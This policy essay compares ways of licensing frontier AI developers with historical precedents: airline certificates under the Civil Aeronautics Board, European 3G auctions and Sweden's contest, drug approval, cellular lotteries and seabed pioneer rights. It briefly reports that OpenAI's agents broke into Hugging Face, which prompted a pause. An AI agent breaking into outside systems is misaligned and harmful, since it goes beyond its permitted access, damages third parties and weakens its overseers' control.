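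The Civil Aeronautics Act of 1938 required airlines to hold a federal certificate for interstate routes, and entitled carriers to one if they had been running a genuine scheduled service before the act passed. The regulator, soon renamed the Civil Aeronautics Board (CAB), ruled on 23 of these claims between 1939 and 1941 and rejected three. Two of the rejected applicants had interrupted their service and had weak finances, and the third only forwarded freight on other companies' planes. Two of the 20 winners never flew under their certificates, and two soon stopped. The other 16 became known as the trunk airlines because they flew the country's main routes.

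The CAB never added a new trunk airline to the original 16. According to the Heritage Foundation's *Airline Deregulation*, written shortly before the system ended, 79 airlines had applied for trunk certificates since 1950, and the board had not granted one to any new domestic airline. Air travel grew about 230-fold between 1939 and 1974. Newcomers could enter only in limited roles. After the Second World War the CAB certified local airlines to serve small cities, but it took care that they did not compete with the trunk airlines. It later let them onto some trunk routes, mainly to cut the subsidies it was paying them. By 1978 mergers had reduced the 16 trunk airlines to ten, which held 90% of the market, according to the legal website FindLaw.

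The airlines outside the CAB's reach are better evidence than the 79 applications, which do not prove that the applicants could have run a good airline. Pacific Southwest Airways flew only within California and Southwest Airlines only within Texas, so neither needed a federal route certificate. GAO's *Lower Airline Costs Per Passenger Are Possible In The United States*, a 1977 study for Congress, found that such airlines used the same or similar large aircraft as the trunk airlines they competed with, and often offered lower fares and more frequent flights.

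Most of the harm came from the later refusals to license new airlines. The original award did little of the damage, because the standard was low and almost every airline that could show a real service met it. A government could therefore copy the 1938 grandfathering without copying the refusals of the next forty years.

### What passengers paid

In *Does Airline Regulation Benefit the Consumer?*, the lawyer Michael Levine compared the $22.50 fare between Los Angeles and San Francisco with the higher fare the CAB had set for the same flight, and concluded that regulation did not benefit consumers. But that route was unusually busy, so its fares were a poor guide to what airlines would have charged elsewhere.

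The economist Theodore Keeler dealt with this problem by calculating fares from costs. He adjusted the trunk airlines' costs for efficiencies that Pacific Southwest had achieved in the 1960s and added a normal return on investment. GAO checked his method, corrected some of the statistics and extended the analysis to 110 routes from 1969 to 1974. It found that actual fares exceeded the estimates by an average of 22% to 52%, depending on the year, and that passengers could have saved $1.4 billion to $1.8 billion a year. Jordan (1975), in *CAB Regulation and Airline Efficiency*, put the excess higher, at as much as 50% to 100%.

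Passengers did get more flights and emptier planes for their money. The CAB had to approve fares, so airlines on the same route generally charged the same and competed by flying more often. In 1971 they filled only 49% of their seats. GAO warned that lower fares would have meant more crowded planes and, on some routes, fewer flights.

The trunk airlines did not keep all the extra revenue. Frequent, half-empty flights cost a lot to run, and an essay from FEE, a free-market foundation, argues that much of the benefit of regulation went to airline employees and aircraft manufacturers. A closed list can thus raise prices a great deal without making the companies on it very rich. Similarly, a licensed AI developer might pass much of its extra revenue to chipmakers, cloud companies and a few sought-after researchers.

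The evidence on safety does not support either side. The Federal Aviation Administration certified planes, pilots and mechanics whether or not the CAB regulated the airline. GAO reported that economic regulation had little effect on safety and that studies had found no correlation between airlines' profits and their fatality rates. Even the airlines' trade association agreed that safety was no argument for or against the CAB.

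This weakens the case that protected AI companies would spend their extra profit on safety. But a strong regulator held every airline to the same safety standard, which left less room for profits to affect safety. Frontier AI has no such regulator yet, so an AI company under heavy competitive pressure might cut corners that an airline could not. The airline evidence suggests that governments should set the safety standard directly, and that closing the list of licensed companies is a poor substitute.

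### Forty years and then an exit

Congress had told the CAB to foster sound economic conditions and prevent "destructive competitive practices", which was a reasonable concern when the industry was small and fragile. The concern persisted after the industry was no longer fragile. In 1953 David Bluestone, a former CAB economist, argued in *The Problem of Competition Among Domestic Trunk Airlines* (Bluestone, 1953) that competition among the trunk airlines had cost at least $84 million that year.

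By 1977 the CAB had concluded that the system no longer served the public interest. It thought it could loosen some rules on its own, but that Congress should decide on such a fundamental change. Congress made that change in October 1978 with the Airline Deregulation Act, *Public Law 95-504* (1978). The act required the CAB to treat safety as its highest priority and to consider the safety implications before authorizing new services.

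New airlines entered quickly after deregulation in 1978, and many failed. Inflation-adjusted fares fell, although they had already been falling as jets replaced propeller planes. The change for the incumbents is clearer. In forty years of regulation, none of the 16 trunk airlines shut down. Six merged into other trunks, so their routes stayed within the group. After deregulation, Braniff collapsed in 1982 and Eastern in 1991.

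American, Delta and United, three of the ten trunks that survived until 1978, are now the three largest airlines in the United States. Their certificates explain only part of this, since all 16 trunks had one and 13 of them no longer exist as separate companies. In 1948, Delta ranked only eighth by seats and distance flown, with less than a sixth of American's capacity. TWA and Eastern, which ranked second and fourth, are gone. American and United were already among the largest airlines before the act, partly because of government airmail contracts.

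The certificates do explain why every large national airline in 1978 dated from before 1938. That head start helped the survivors build hubs and buy weaker rivals, and they also kept the airport slots they held in 1985. Southwest, which grew up in Texas outside the CAB's control, became the country's fourth-largest airline. But no other newcomer has come close to that size in almost fifty years of open entry. Either the head start was very durable or large networks would have won anyway, and we can't tell which from the airline history.

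### Whether the airlines controlled their regulator

Economists call it regulatory capture when an industry gains control of the agency that regulates it. The standard theory comes from Stigler (1971), who argued that industries seek regulation the way they would buy any product. They want subsidies, limits on entry, rules that weaken substitutes for what they sell, and control over prices. They usually prefer entry limits to subsidies, because every newcomer would claim a share of a subsidy. They tend to succeed because a few companies with a lot at stake will organize and donate money, while each voter loses too little to pay attention.

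Grandfathering fits this theory well. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out that exempting incumbents from a new requirement raises entrants' relative costs. But they also raise several objections to Stigler. He claimed that industry acquires regulation "as a rule", yet companies have often fought new regulation and lost, as they did over environmental law in the 1970s. He barely distinguished between legislators and agency staff, who face different incentives. His evidence was also weak. For example, he found that states set stricter limits on truck weights where railroads ran short routes and so competed more with trucks. The railroads' influence may explain this, but so may population density, since sparsely populated states would have both longer rail routes and less danger from heavy trucks.

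The CAB's behavior mostly fits Stigler's theory. It thought there were enough trunk airlines and felt obliged to protect them from the local airlines. Young travelers sent it piles of letters when it considered ending discounted youth fares, but the letters had little effect on its decisions. Chicago Booth's *How George Stigler Changed the Analysis of Regulation* describes a 1972 survey by Jordan, which found that regulation had little effect on industries that were already monopolies, such as electricity. Where companies would otherwise have competed, as in transportation, regulation usually reduced output, raised prices and created economic rent.

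Deregulation, however, is hard to explain if the agency was fully captured. A senator's subcommittee asked for the GAO study, the CAB came to oppose its own system, and Congress removed the incumbents' protection. Carrigan and Coglianese describe a later version of the theory, by Sam Peltzman, that explains this better because it assumes officials weigh the support they can get from consumers as well as from the industry. Inflation and a fuel crisis in the 1970s made the public resent fares, which gave politicians more to gain from opposing the airlines.

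The third claim is therefore too strong. Protected incumbents gained great influence over their regulator, but that influence did end, although it took a political upheaval. A forty-year delay would be far more serious in AI, where a model can fall behind within months.

### Critics who see AI rules as protection

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a joint slowdown by the leading AI developers. Outside evaluators would work inside each company and check that it kept to the agreement. Within a day Sam Altman agreed that OpenAI would let evaluators in too. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, accused them of trying to form a cartel. If they insisted on their own regulatory framework, he wrote, it would be "just another bid for regulatory capture".

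The commentator Erick Erickson developed the charge in *Against AI regulatory capture* (The Alpena News, 2026), comparing the companies to the airlines under the Civil Aeronautics Board. He notes that Amodei wanted the government to mediate the talks because competitors who agreed privately on how fast to move could break antitrust law. He also argues that audits are a fixed cost, which a large company can absorb and a start-up cannot, while legal liability for harm would grow with what a product does. He estimates that Meta's open models trail the best closed ones by about four months and thinks the gap will close unless the government keeps it open.

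Joe Lonsdale, an investor in Anthropic, also objects. He said at a Reuters event that what OpenAI and Anthropic were pushing was "very dangerous" and could lead to an oligopoly with control over policy, according to Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Market Control?* (2026). His criticism is more credible because protecting Anthropic would presumably make his investment worth more, although his firm also backs many other technology companies.

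These critics criticize approval rules and coordinated slowdowns in general, and automatic licenses only by implication. They are right about fixed costs, but those costs matter less at the frontier than they suggest. If an audit cost $20 million, it would equal 40% of the revenue of a start-up with $50 million in sales, but it would add at most 2% to the spending of a developer that met the FRONTIER Act's $1 billion spending test. Audit costs shut out start-ups mainly if a law also applies to models far below the frontier.

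The effect of a slowdown depends on who has to slow down. If the limits apply only to the leaders, the companies behind them catch up faster. If the limits stop everyone at once, the gap stays open, and whoever has the best product at the time keeps selling it. Erickson's criticism is therefore strong when applied to a general freeze but weak when applied to a limit on the leaders alone.

There is also good evidence that the companies' fears are sincere. In a blog post quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. OpenAI had paused parts of its frontier development after its agents broke into Hugging Face. More than 1,200 employees of the leading labs had already asked the government to help build the tools for a slowdown (Nolan,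 *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, July 2026). The bill Anthropic was circulating in October would have made it harder for the government to block a model, which is hard to reconcile with seeking protection through licensing.

A license excludes entrants just as effectively when the people proposing it sincerely want safety as when they are a cartel. Many of those employees also own shares in their companies.

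### The cost of reaching the frontier

The best reply to the critics is that hardly anyone can afford to enter anyway. In *Old Moats for New Models*, Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj predicted that the market would be highly concentrated even without licenses. They doubted that patents or secrecy would keep competitors out for long. They expected incumbents to rely on assets that newcomers need and cannot easily get, including computing power, systems for serving models to customers, private training data, the information that users generate, and even safety and governance procedures. Entrants would build applications on the leaders' models, much as the CAB left new airlines to serve small cities.

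Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent about $131 billion on data centers and other capital projects in the first quarter of 2026 and expected to spend roughly $700 billion over the year, according to Senate testimony by West (2026). Fortune reported that Anthropic disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, in a securities filing on November 2. That is more than 50 times its third-quarter revenue. In December 2025, former FCC chairman Tom Wheeler warned that three companies controlled two-thirds of AI computing power (Broadband Breakfast, *Brookings Panelists*, 2025).

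Still, high costs have not stopped new companies from joining the leaders. If a government had closed the list of license holders at the end of 2020, it would have excluded Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded the next year. A list closed at the end of 2022 would have excluded xAI and DeepSeek. If a license had required a model at the frontier by September 2026, Meta might not have qualified. Its Muse Wonder, released in October, was its first model at the frontier alongside those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to Patience (2026), in *Patience on AI*. Each of these companies had rich backers or owners, so high costs limit the field to well-funded companies but still allow new ones to enter.

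The leading company also keeps changing. The independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first on October 28, and three weeks later Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra held the top two places. The best Chinese models with public weights are some months behind. Three days after Muse Wonder, Meta published the weights of another model, which can run on two desktop computers. Nick Patience argues that such models limit what the leading companies can charge, even if few customers use them, because customers can threaten to switch.

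### What a license would add

A cap on licenses has no effect if fewer companies can afford to build a frontier model than there are licenses. If four companies can afford one and the government offers five licenses, cost excludes everyone else. But suppose the law defines frontier models by a fixed amount of computing, and the price of that computing halves every year. A training run that costs $10 billion today would cost $1.25 billion in three years, and perhaps twenty companies could pay for it. The cap would then exclude all but the five license holders until the government changed the list.

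The license also stops rich companies, the entrants who matter most. They can get past a cost barrier by spending money, as Meta did, but they cannot get onto a list whose cutoff date has passed. They would have to buy an incumbent, if the law allowed transfers.

Followers threaten incumbents' profits even when they never take the lead. In June 2026 Dean Ball, who was OpenAI's head of strategic futures by September, wrote that a lab recovers a significant share of a model's training cost in the first few months after release, and then competitors catch up and margins shrink (quoted in Willison 2026). Suppose a new model earns $1 billion a month for four months, until followers match it, and $200 million a month after that. It would earn $5.6 billion in its first year. If a license kept the followers off the market for the whole year, it would earn $12 billion, and the extra $6.4 billion would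 be rent.

That is an upper limit, because the other license holders would still compete with one another, and prices would fall anyway if three of them kept matching each other's models. The license would raise prices most if followers outside the list are what force prices down, as Patience thinks. People would also keep using public weights they had already downloaded, and an American law could not stop a Chinese company from selling abroad. American customers might then pay more than foreign ones for similar AI.

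Jordan's survey of older industries also suggests that a closed list would change little if frontier AI is heading toward monopoly anyway. But if several companies would otherwise compete, as they do now, a closed list is likely to harm the public considerably, and the harm would grow as the technology became cheaper.

### A holder too important to punish

An incumbent could also become so important that the government would not dare revoke its license. This danger differs from entrenchment. It could arise under open competition if one company grew large enough, and it would weaken safety rules even if that company had no influence over officials and charged low prices.

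A license is harder to revoke when there are few holders, because the others have to grow more to replace the one that loses it. If all holders serve equal shares of customers, each remaining holder would need to grow by about 11% when there were ten to begin with, 25% when there were five, 50% when there were three, and 100% when there were two. Computing power is already scarce, so a regulator with two or three holders could hardly revoke a license without cutting off customers who depend on the service.

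Financial dependence on AI companies adds to the problem. Roughly 40% of the American stock market is tied to expectations about AI, and about a third of the country's wealth is in those shares, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Revoking a leading developer's license could therefore hurt millions of people who had never used its products, and the company's lawyers would certainly use this to argue against revocation.

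The CAB revoked only one of its original 20 certificates, which belonged to a freight carrier that had never begun flying. That decision was easy because nobody depended on the carrier. When larger airlines disappeared, the board handled it through mergers, each of which left fewer, bigger companies. A financial crash in AI could have the same effect. Wheeler warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* (2026) that dominant companies may absorb their rivals after a bust unless regulators act first. If licenses were automatic and transferable, the survivors could also collect the failed companies' licenses and, like the remaining airlines, would become harder to discipline.

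The US government has shown some willingness to act against a leading AI company. In June 2026, its export controls in effect took two Anthropic models off the market. But the restriction was temporary and applied only to particular models. Anthropic kept its other products, and by November it was releasing new versions of one of the two models. Revoking a company's permission to develop frontier AI at all would be a much larger step, and no government has tried it.

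## How open competition would pick license holders

Under open competition, a government can turn away a weak incumbent without revoking a license, because no company holds one until it has won it. Which companies win depends on the procedure. In 2000 and 2001, European governments used several procedures, including auctions and contests, to award very similar licenses for third-generation (3G) mobile networks, which brought fast internet access to phones. The results show how incumbents fare under each.

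### Why thirteen companies bid in Britain and six in the Netherlands

In an ascending auction, the price rises until only as many bidders remain as there are licenses. Britain used this format for the first 3G auction, in March and April 2000. Four companies already ran mobile networks there, and the government offered five licenses. No bidder could win more than one, so at least one license had to go to an entrant. The government also reserved the largest license for entrants. Binmore and Klemperer, the economists who led the team that advised on the design, report in *The Biggest Auction Ever* (2001) that nine entrants bid against the four incumbents and that the auction raised about £22.5 billion, or about 2.5% of the country's annual output.

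The Netherlands copied the British format three months later, but it had five incumbents for its five licenses. Klemperer (2001) reports in *How (Not) to Run Auctions* that the strongest potential entrants made deals with incumbents instead of bidding against them. The only entrant to take part was Versatel, which was weak. It stopped bidding after Telfort, an incumbent, threatened to sue it for damages if it continued. The government had forecast almost €10 billion but raised less than €3 billion.

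An entrant has to spend money before it can bid. Suppose preparing a bid costs 3 and winning is worth 40 after paying for the license. Bidding then makes sense only if the entrant has at least a 7.5% chance of winning. If nine equal entrants compete for one spare license, each has about an 11% chance, so all nine bid. If there is no spare license, an entrant has to outbid an incumbent that already has customers, a known brand and radio masts, and can usually afford to top any offer. An entrant that puts its chance at 2% stays away, and the incumbents then have nobody to bid against.

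| Country and date | Incumbents | Licenses | Bidders | Euros raised per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, spring 2000 | 4 | 5 | 13 | 650 |
| Netherlands, July 2000 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 170 |
| Belgium, March 2001 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 45 |
| Greece, July 2001 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 45 |
| Denmark, September 2001 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 95 |

Offering more licenses than there are existing operators does not guarantee that newcomers will bid. Belgium and Greece each offered an extra license in their 2001 3G auctions and could not sell it. By then investors had lost their enthusiasm for 3G, and companies had learned from the British auction which rivals they could not beat.

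Denmark had no more licenses than incumbents but attracted one entrant by using sealed bids. Each company made one offer without seeing the others, and the government kept the number of bidders secret, so an incumbent could not wait for an entrant's offer and top it. The entrant won a license and displaced an incumbent, and revenue was almost double most forecasts. Klemperer had an interest in defending the British auction, but he had predicted the Dutch failure, and the Danish designers had read his work.

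Incumbents understood how much the auction format mattered. When Britain expected to have only four licenses, incumbents fiercely criticized its plan to finish the auction with sealed bids. Incumbents in Hong Kong persuaded the government to drop a design like Denmark's, and only four companies entered the auction for four licenses.

An AI auction could fail in the same way. The analyst Nick Patience counted four American companies with models at the frontier in October 2026. If the government offered four licenses in an ascending auction, those four might well be the only bidders, and each would automatically get a license at a low price. Sealed bids or a fifth license would give entrants more reason to apply. The government would also have to stop entrants from teaming up with incumbents before the auction, which is harder in AI because large technology companies already own stakes in several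 developers.

Binmore and Klemperer reject the complaint that auctions raise prices for customers. A company charges whatever earns it the most, regardless of what it paid for its license. A royalty on sales is different because it adds to the cost of each sale. They also reject the complaint that incumbents have to bid to protect their existing business, since entrants with no existing business to protect had pushed up license prices. But no European 3G auction offered fewer licenses than there were incumbents. A cap on AI licenses might do so, and some incumbents would then be bidding to survive.

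### Sweden's contest and the loser that came back

Sweden's telecom regulator, PTS, concluded that the law ruled out auctions and lotteries, because PTS had to award licenses on factual grounds tied to the law's aims. In 2000 it instead held a contest for four 3G licenses, and ten applicants entered. According to *3G Mobile Policy*, by Hultén, Andersson and Valiente, PTS first checked whether each applicant had the money, technology, business plan and expertise to build the network it proposed. It then scored the remaining applicants on how many people and how much land they promised to cover, and how soon.

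Telia, the former state monopoly, had 51% of the mobile market but failed the first stage. It had proposed 4,100 base stations, while HI3G, a newcomer, promised about 20,000. PTS estimated that Telia would need three times as many in the countryside, and that videoconferencing would be impossible in more than half of its network. Five applicants reached the second stage. Four promised to cover practically everyone by the end of 2003, and each received the maximum of 3,977 points. The fifth, Telenordia, promised 98%, received 3,940 points and got no license.

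Sweden's 3G contest shows that a regulator can reject a dominant incumbent, which the FCC almost never did in its broadcast hearings. But the second stage mostly measured how much applicants were willing to promise. A year later the winners had applied for only 700 building permits, about two months' worth under their license terms, according to RCR Wireless' *Sweden warns 3G carriers they could lose licenses without buildout*. Orange, one of the four winners, asked for three more years and permission to cover 8.3 million people instead of 8.86 million, according to The Register's *Orange Sweden seeks 3G delays, rural release* (2002).

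PTS refused a similar request for a two-year extension from Vodafone's Swedish company, according to The Independent's *Sweden rejects 3G delay for Vodafone*. It also kept pressing Orange, which had failed to win a postponement and announced its exit in December 2002. Gregson (2002), in *Orange withdraws from Swedish mobile market*, names the regulator's pressure as one of Orange's reasons. The French regulator, by contrast, gave its license holders another 28 months to meet their first coverage target (ARCEP, 2004). Extending deadlines is unfair to applicants that lost because they promised less, but enforcing them strictly can drive out a winner.

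Telia, which PTS had rejected for planning too small a network, challenged the decision in court and lost in June 2001. By then it had little need to win, because 23 days after the contest ended it had announced a deal with Tele2, one of the winners, to build a network together. Tele2 transferred its license to a company that the two owned equally, according to ITU's *Trends in Telecommunication Reform 2016* (2016). After Orange gave up on Sweden, the joint company agreed to buy Orange's license too, RCR Wireless reported. Telia later announced that the shared network reached 8.86 million people, which met the license condition.

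After losing the contest, Telia could not own a license alone, but it stayed in the market because it had customers, sites and money that a winner could use, and because Sweden allowed license holders to share networks. Sharing also cut the estimated cost of covering the country from 100 billion kronor to 30 billion. Orange, one of the winners, argued that it had applied on the understanding that there would be four operators, and that Telia's return as a fifth voided the original terms.

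A rejected AI developer with chips and experienced researchers would be an attractive partner for a license holder. Whether a government should allow such a partnership depends on why it capped licenses. If it wanted fewer sites to inspect, sharing helps, as in Sweden, where operators planned four networks and soon moved toward two. If it wanted to keep frontier models away from developers with poor safety practices, a partnership could bring back a company the regulator had just rejected. The law could require the regulator to approve each partnership and hold the joint project to all the winner's license conditions.

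### A pass mark without a cap

Drug approval is a familiar way of licensing everyone who passes a test. A company tests a compound in the laboratory and on animals, then asks the FDA for permission to try it on people. Trials usually have three phases, starting with a small group to check safety and ending with large comparisons against a placebo or an existing treatment. The FDA approves the drug if the results show that it works and that its benefits outweigh its risks. The drug does not have to be better than those already approved for the same condition. A rejected company can gather more evidence and apply again.

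For AI, this procedure would select developers that can produce convincing evidence and pay for it. But the total risk would grow with the number of developers. If each has an independent 0.5% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, the combined risk is about 5% with ten developers and about 18% with forty. To keep the total at 5% with forty developers, the regulator would have to cut each one's risk to about 0.125%. A pass mark can therefore replace a cap only if the regulator raises it as more developers pass.

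AI models also change more often than drugs. An approved drug remains the same molecule, but developers were already updating some models nearly every week in 2025, according to *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025). A regulator would have to decide which updates need a new test.

The number of license holders can stop growing even without a cap. American law sets no limit on the number of nuclear reactors, yet regulators authorized no new ones for construction between 1978 and 2012. Rising costs, weak demand for electricity and the Three Mile Island accident explain much of the gap, so the approval process was not solely responsible. But the companies that already had reactors kept running them, so the effect on entrants was much like that of a closed list.

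### Where the line should lie

A law also has to say which AI developers need to take the test. The most common measure is the number of computing operations used to train a model. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, compares two thresholds. The EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk. An executive order by President Biden, which President Trump revoked, used 10^26.

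Anthropic's leaked draft bill of October 2026 also set its threshold at 10^25 operations. On October 17, David Sacks posted that some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that as written it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports that leading models now take about 10^27 operations, a hundred times the proposed threshold, and that on November 30 Sacks too argued that compliance costs favor large laboratories.

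Ball made a similar point in 2025, warning that a fixed threshold would eventually cover smaller firms as the frontier moved. But his figures also support the other side. He estimated that training methods were becoming about 400% more efficient each year, so developers could match a given capability a year later with roughly a fifth of the computing. At that rate, in about three years a model trained with 10^25 operations would match one that takes 10^27 today. The startups that Sacks wants to protect would then be building models as capable as those that worry lawmakers now.

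Whether those startups should need a license depends on what makes a model dangerous. A model that can help someone make a biological weapon is dangerous even if a hundred companies have better models, so a fixed threshold makes sense for that danger. Ball focuses on the frontier because new capabilities appear there first, when society is least prepared for them. On that view, the threshold should rise as the leading models improve. Both concerns are reasonable, and a law could use a fixed threshold for a few specific dangers and a moving one for everything else.

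Ball would regulate companies rather than models, partly because a company is easier to define than a constantly changing model. The July text of the FRONTIER Act partly does this by placing its heavier duties on large developers. A small company with an efficient method could still build a dangerous model without being covered. Caputo sees another problem with any threshold based on training compute, because developers can also improve results by letting a model reason longer when it answers. Training runs have continued to grow since he wrote, so training compute is still some guide to capability, but a model just below the threshold may outperform one above it.

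The line matters much more for a license than for the bill that Sacks attacked. Anthropic's draft would let the government block a model only if it posed an imminent risk of catastrophe, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026). A startup above the line would have extra duties but could release its model without waiting for permission. Under a license it would have to wait, perhaps for months, while its money ran out.

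A regulator could reduce that burden by giving every model above a low threshold a short, standard test of dangerous capabilities at public expense. Only models that scored worryingly high would need the full examination.

### Lotteries

The United States awarded many of its early cellular phone licenses by lottery in the 1980s. The FCC received nearly 400,000 applications, many from people who did not intend to run a phone company. In 1989 a group of dentists won the license for Cape Cod and sold it to Southwestern Bell for $41 million. Large phone companies still ended up with licenses, but much of the licenses' value went to lottery winners who resold them. The FCC turned to auctions in 1994, and the first series raised $20 billion, twice the original estimate.

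An open lottery for AI licenses would attract shell companies in the same way. A lottery limited to applicants that pass a strict test, with a ban on quick resale, would be more defensible. It would be most useful when the regulator could not tell the applicants apart. Sweden came close to this problem because its four winners had identical scores, and Hultén and colleagues ask what would have happened if a fifth applicant had also received the maximum score.

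### Whether competition would reward the wrong developers

An auction can favor companies that skimp on safety, because they can afford to bid more. One remedy is to make developers pay for the harm they cause, so that risk lowers what a license is worth to them. Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks prefers product liability to an approval regime. The EU's strict liability rules take effect on December 9.

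Liability can change who wins an auction. Suppose a careless developer expects a license to bring in $10 billion and has a 2% chance of causing a $200 billion disaster. A careful rival expects $8 billion and has a 0.1% chance of causing the same disaster. If neither has to pay for the disaster, the careless developer can outbid the careful one. If both would have to pay in full, the license is worth $6 billion to the careless developer and $7.8 billion to the careful one, so the careful one wins. But if neither could pay more than $50 billion, the license is worth $9 billion to the careless developer and $7.95 billion to the careful one, so the careless one wins again.

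A government that auctions AI licenses needs a safety test that applicants must pass before they can bid. Britain set a similar requirement for coverage in its 2000 auction of 3G mobile licenses, where every winner had to build a network reaching at least 80% of the population by 2007. Bidders knew this in advance and could allow for the cost. Among the companies that pass a safety test, an auction still favors the one that spends least on additional safety, so the government should set the pass mark at a level of safety it would accept from the winner.

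A high price might also make the winner hurry. Two British winners said that paying so much had encouraged them to develop 3G services faster. By Binmore and Klemperer's reasoning, money already spent should not affect such decisions, but managers evidently think otherwise. Faster development was welcome in telecoms, but an AI company in a hurry might cut its safety tests short. The government could collect the price in annual installments and suspend them during any safety pause the regulator approved.

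If the regulator gave credit for technical ability, comparative selection could cause the same rush to train large models as a future cutoff date. The regulator can avoid this by scoring security, incident handling and safety test results, and by considering only models that existed when it announced the contest. Entrants with no frontier model could show how they protect and test smaller ones. Applicants might still exaggerate their future safety plans, as applicants for Sweden's 3G licenses exaggerated the coverage they would provide. To discourage this, the government could require a large deposit from each winner and keep it if the winner broke a promise.

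### What happens to those who lose

A company that lost an open competition might have to abandon a model partway through training and dismiss researchers. Losing a mobile license contest was less disruptive, because companies kept their existing networks and missed only the next generation. Denmark also required its winners to rent capacity to companies without licenses, so the incumbent that lost there could still sell 3G services.

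An AI law could likewise let losers keep selling models that had passed their safety tests, and require winners to offer losers access to newer models at a fair price. This would reduce the loss but not remove it, because an AI model becomes outdated much faster than a phone network. The regulator could also announce results well before the licenses took effect and let losers sell their chips and unfinished work to winners. It would have to watch losers closely as they shut down, because a failing company may stop paying for the security that keeps its models from being stolen.

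Automatic licenses would also cause closures, because developers that started after the cutoff date would have to stop. Open competition would spread the risk of closure across all developers, which is fairer but gives the largest companies more reason to fight the law.

The objection is hardest to answer when the competitors are states. The United States or China would not give up frontier AI because another country had offered more money or scored higher. Competition could instead take place inside each country. For 3G, an international agreement fixed how much of the radio spectrum Europe would use, and each government then chose its own way of awarding licenses. The Spanish company Telefónica and its partners paid more than $7 billion for a German license and almost nothing for a Spanish one.

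A treaty on AI could similarly fix how many developers each country may license and let national governments choose the companies. Dividing the licenses among countries would be much harder than dividing frequencies. Under a worldwide cap on AI developers, each license given to one country would leave one fewer for the others, whereas a Spanish phone license did not reduce the number Germany could issue. The leading states would probably insist on at least as many licenses as they have developers today.

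## Rules that combine automatic licenses with competition

In 1982 the negotiators of the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea had to divide scarce rights among states and companies to explore the deep seabed, beyond any country's waters, for polymetallic nodules (lumps of rock rich in manganese, nickel, cobalt and copper). Several countries and four groups of companies had already spent heavily on surveys. The conference gave them a head start but made each one hand over half of the area it applied for. This is the closest precedent for licensing both states and companies, but no AI proposal appears to build on it, so its lessons for AI are inferences.

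### Pioneer investors on the seabed

The conference adopted Resolution II together with the convention on April 30, 1982. The text in the United Nations records defines a "pioneer investor" mainly by spending, with a minimum of $30 million on seabed exploration, including at least $3 million on the area the investor wanted. France, India, Japan and the Soviet Union could qualify, and so could the four consortia, whose members came from eight industrialized countries. They had to reach the threshold before January 1, 1983, but developing states had until January 1, 1985.

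Both cutoff dates were in the future, so a country could still rush to qualify. That would have done little harm, because the money had to be spent on surveys and equipment.

An applicant had to propose a seabed area large enough for two mines, split it into two parts of equal estimated value and supply its data on both. Within 45 days, a preparatory commission picked one part and reserved it for developing states and for the Enterprise, the seabed regulator's own planned mining company. The applicant received the other part. It had good reason to make the two equal because it didn't know which one it would keep. A government that capped the computing power available for frontier training could use the same method. An incumbent would divide its requested allowance into two packages, and the regulator would choose which one to reserve for entrants.

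The pioneer's own part could cover at most 150,000 square kilometers, an area a little larger than Greece. The pioneer had to return 20% of it within three years, another 10% within five, and normally 20% more after eight, leaving it with half. It also had to pay a $250,000 application fee and $1 million a year, spend regularly on exploration, share technology, and train staff chosen by the commission. If asked, it also had to explore the reserved areas at the commission's expense.

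Many of these duties were reduced or delayed once the pioneers had their areas. The Preparatory Commission for the International Seabed Authority's *Report on the Status of the Implementation of the Obligations* (1994) records that the commission waived the $1 million annual fee back to the date of registration and never decided how much each pioneer had to spend. It also deferred the duty of France, Japan and Russia to explore a reserved area. India returned the first 20% of its area in August 1994, four years late, and China postponed its first return after its research ship sank. The commission had some excuse, since its experts had concluded that commercial mining would not begin before 2000 and probably not before 2010. The training did go ahead, which suggests that an AI regulator might do better to collect in-kind contributions early, for example by having incumbents train its evaluators.

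### Why the consortia stayed out

Seven pioneers registered between 1987 and 1994: India, France, Japan, the Soviet Union, China, South Korea and Interoceanmetal, a joint organization of Eastern European states and Cuba. None of the four Western consortia registered. Their eligibility depended on their governments signing the convention, which the United States, Britain and West Germany refused to do. In *The Development of the Regime for Deep Seabed Mining*, Nandan, Lodge and Rosenne (2002) attribute the refusals mainly to the seabed rules, which required miners to transfer technology and subsidize the Enterprise, which would have competed with them.

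The offer therefore failed the joining condition, because its terms made even an automatic place worth too little. The UN General Assembly's *Agreement relating to the implementation of Part XI* (1994) dropped both requirements. The consortia could still use the $30 million test to prove their financial and technical fitness, and their contracts had to be as favorable as the pioneers'. Germany and Britain later joined the convention, but the United States has not.

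### From pioneer status to an ordinary contract

The 1994 agreement gave pioneers three years to apply for an ordinary exploration contract. If they submitted the reports they had already filed and a certificate describing how far they had met their duties, the agreement treated the application as approved. According to the International Seabed Authority's *Plans of Work for Exploration of the Government of India* (1998), all seven applied on August 19, 1997, and the Authority's council noted nine days later that their plans counted as approved. South Korea had registered too late to get a certificate, so the Authority accepted a statement about its progress instead.

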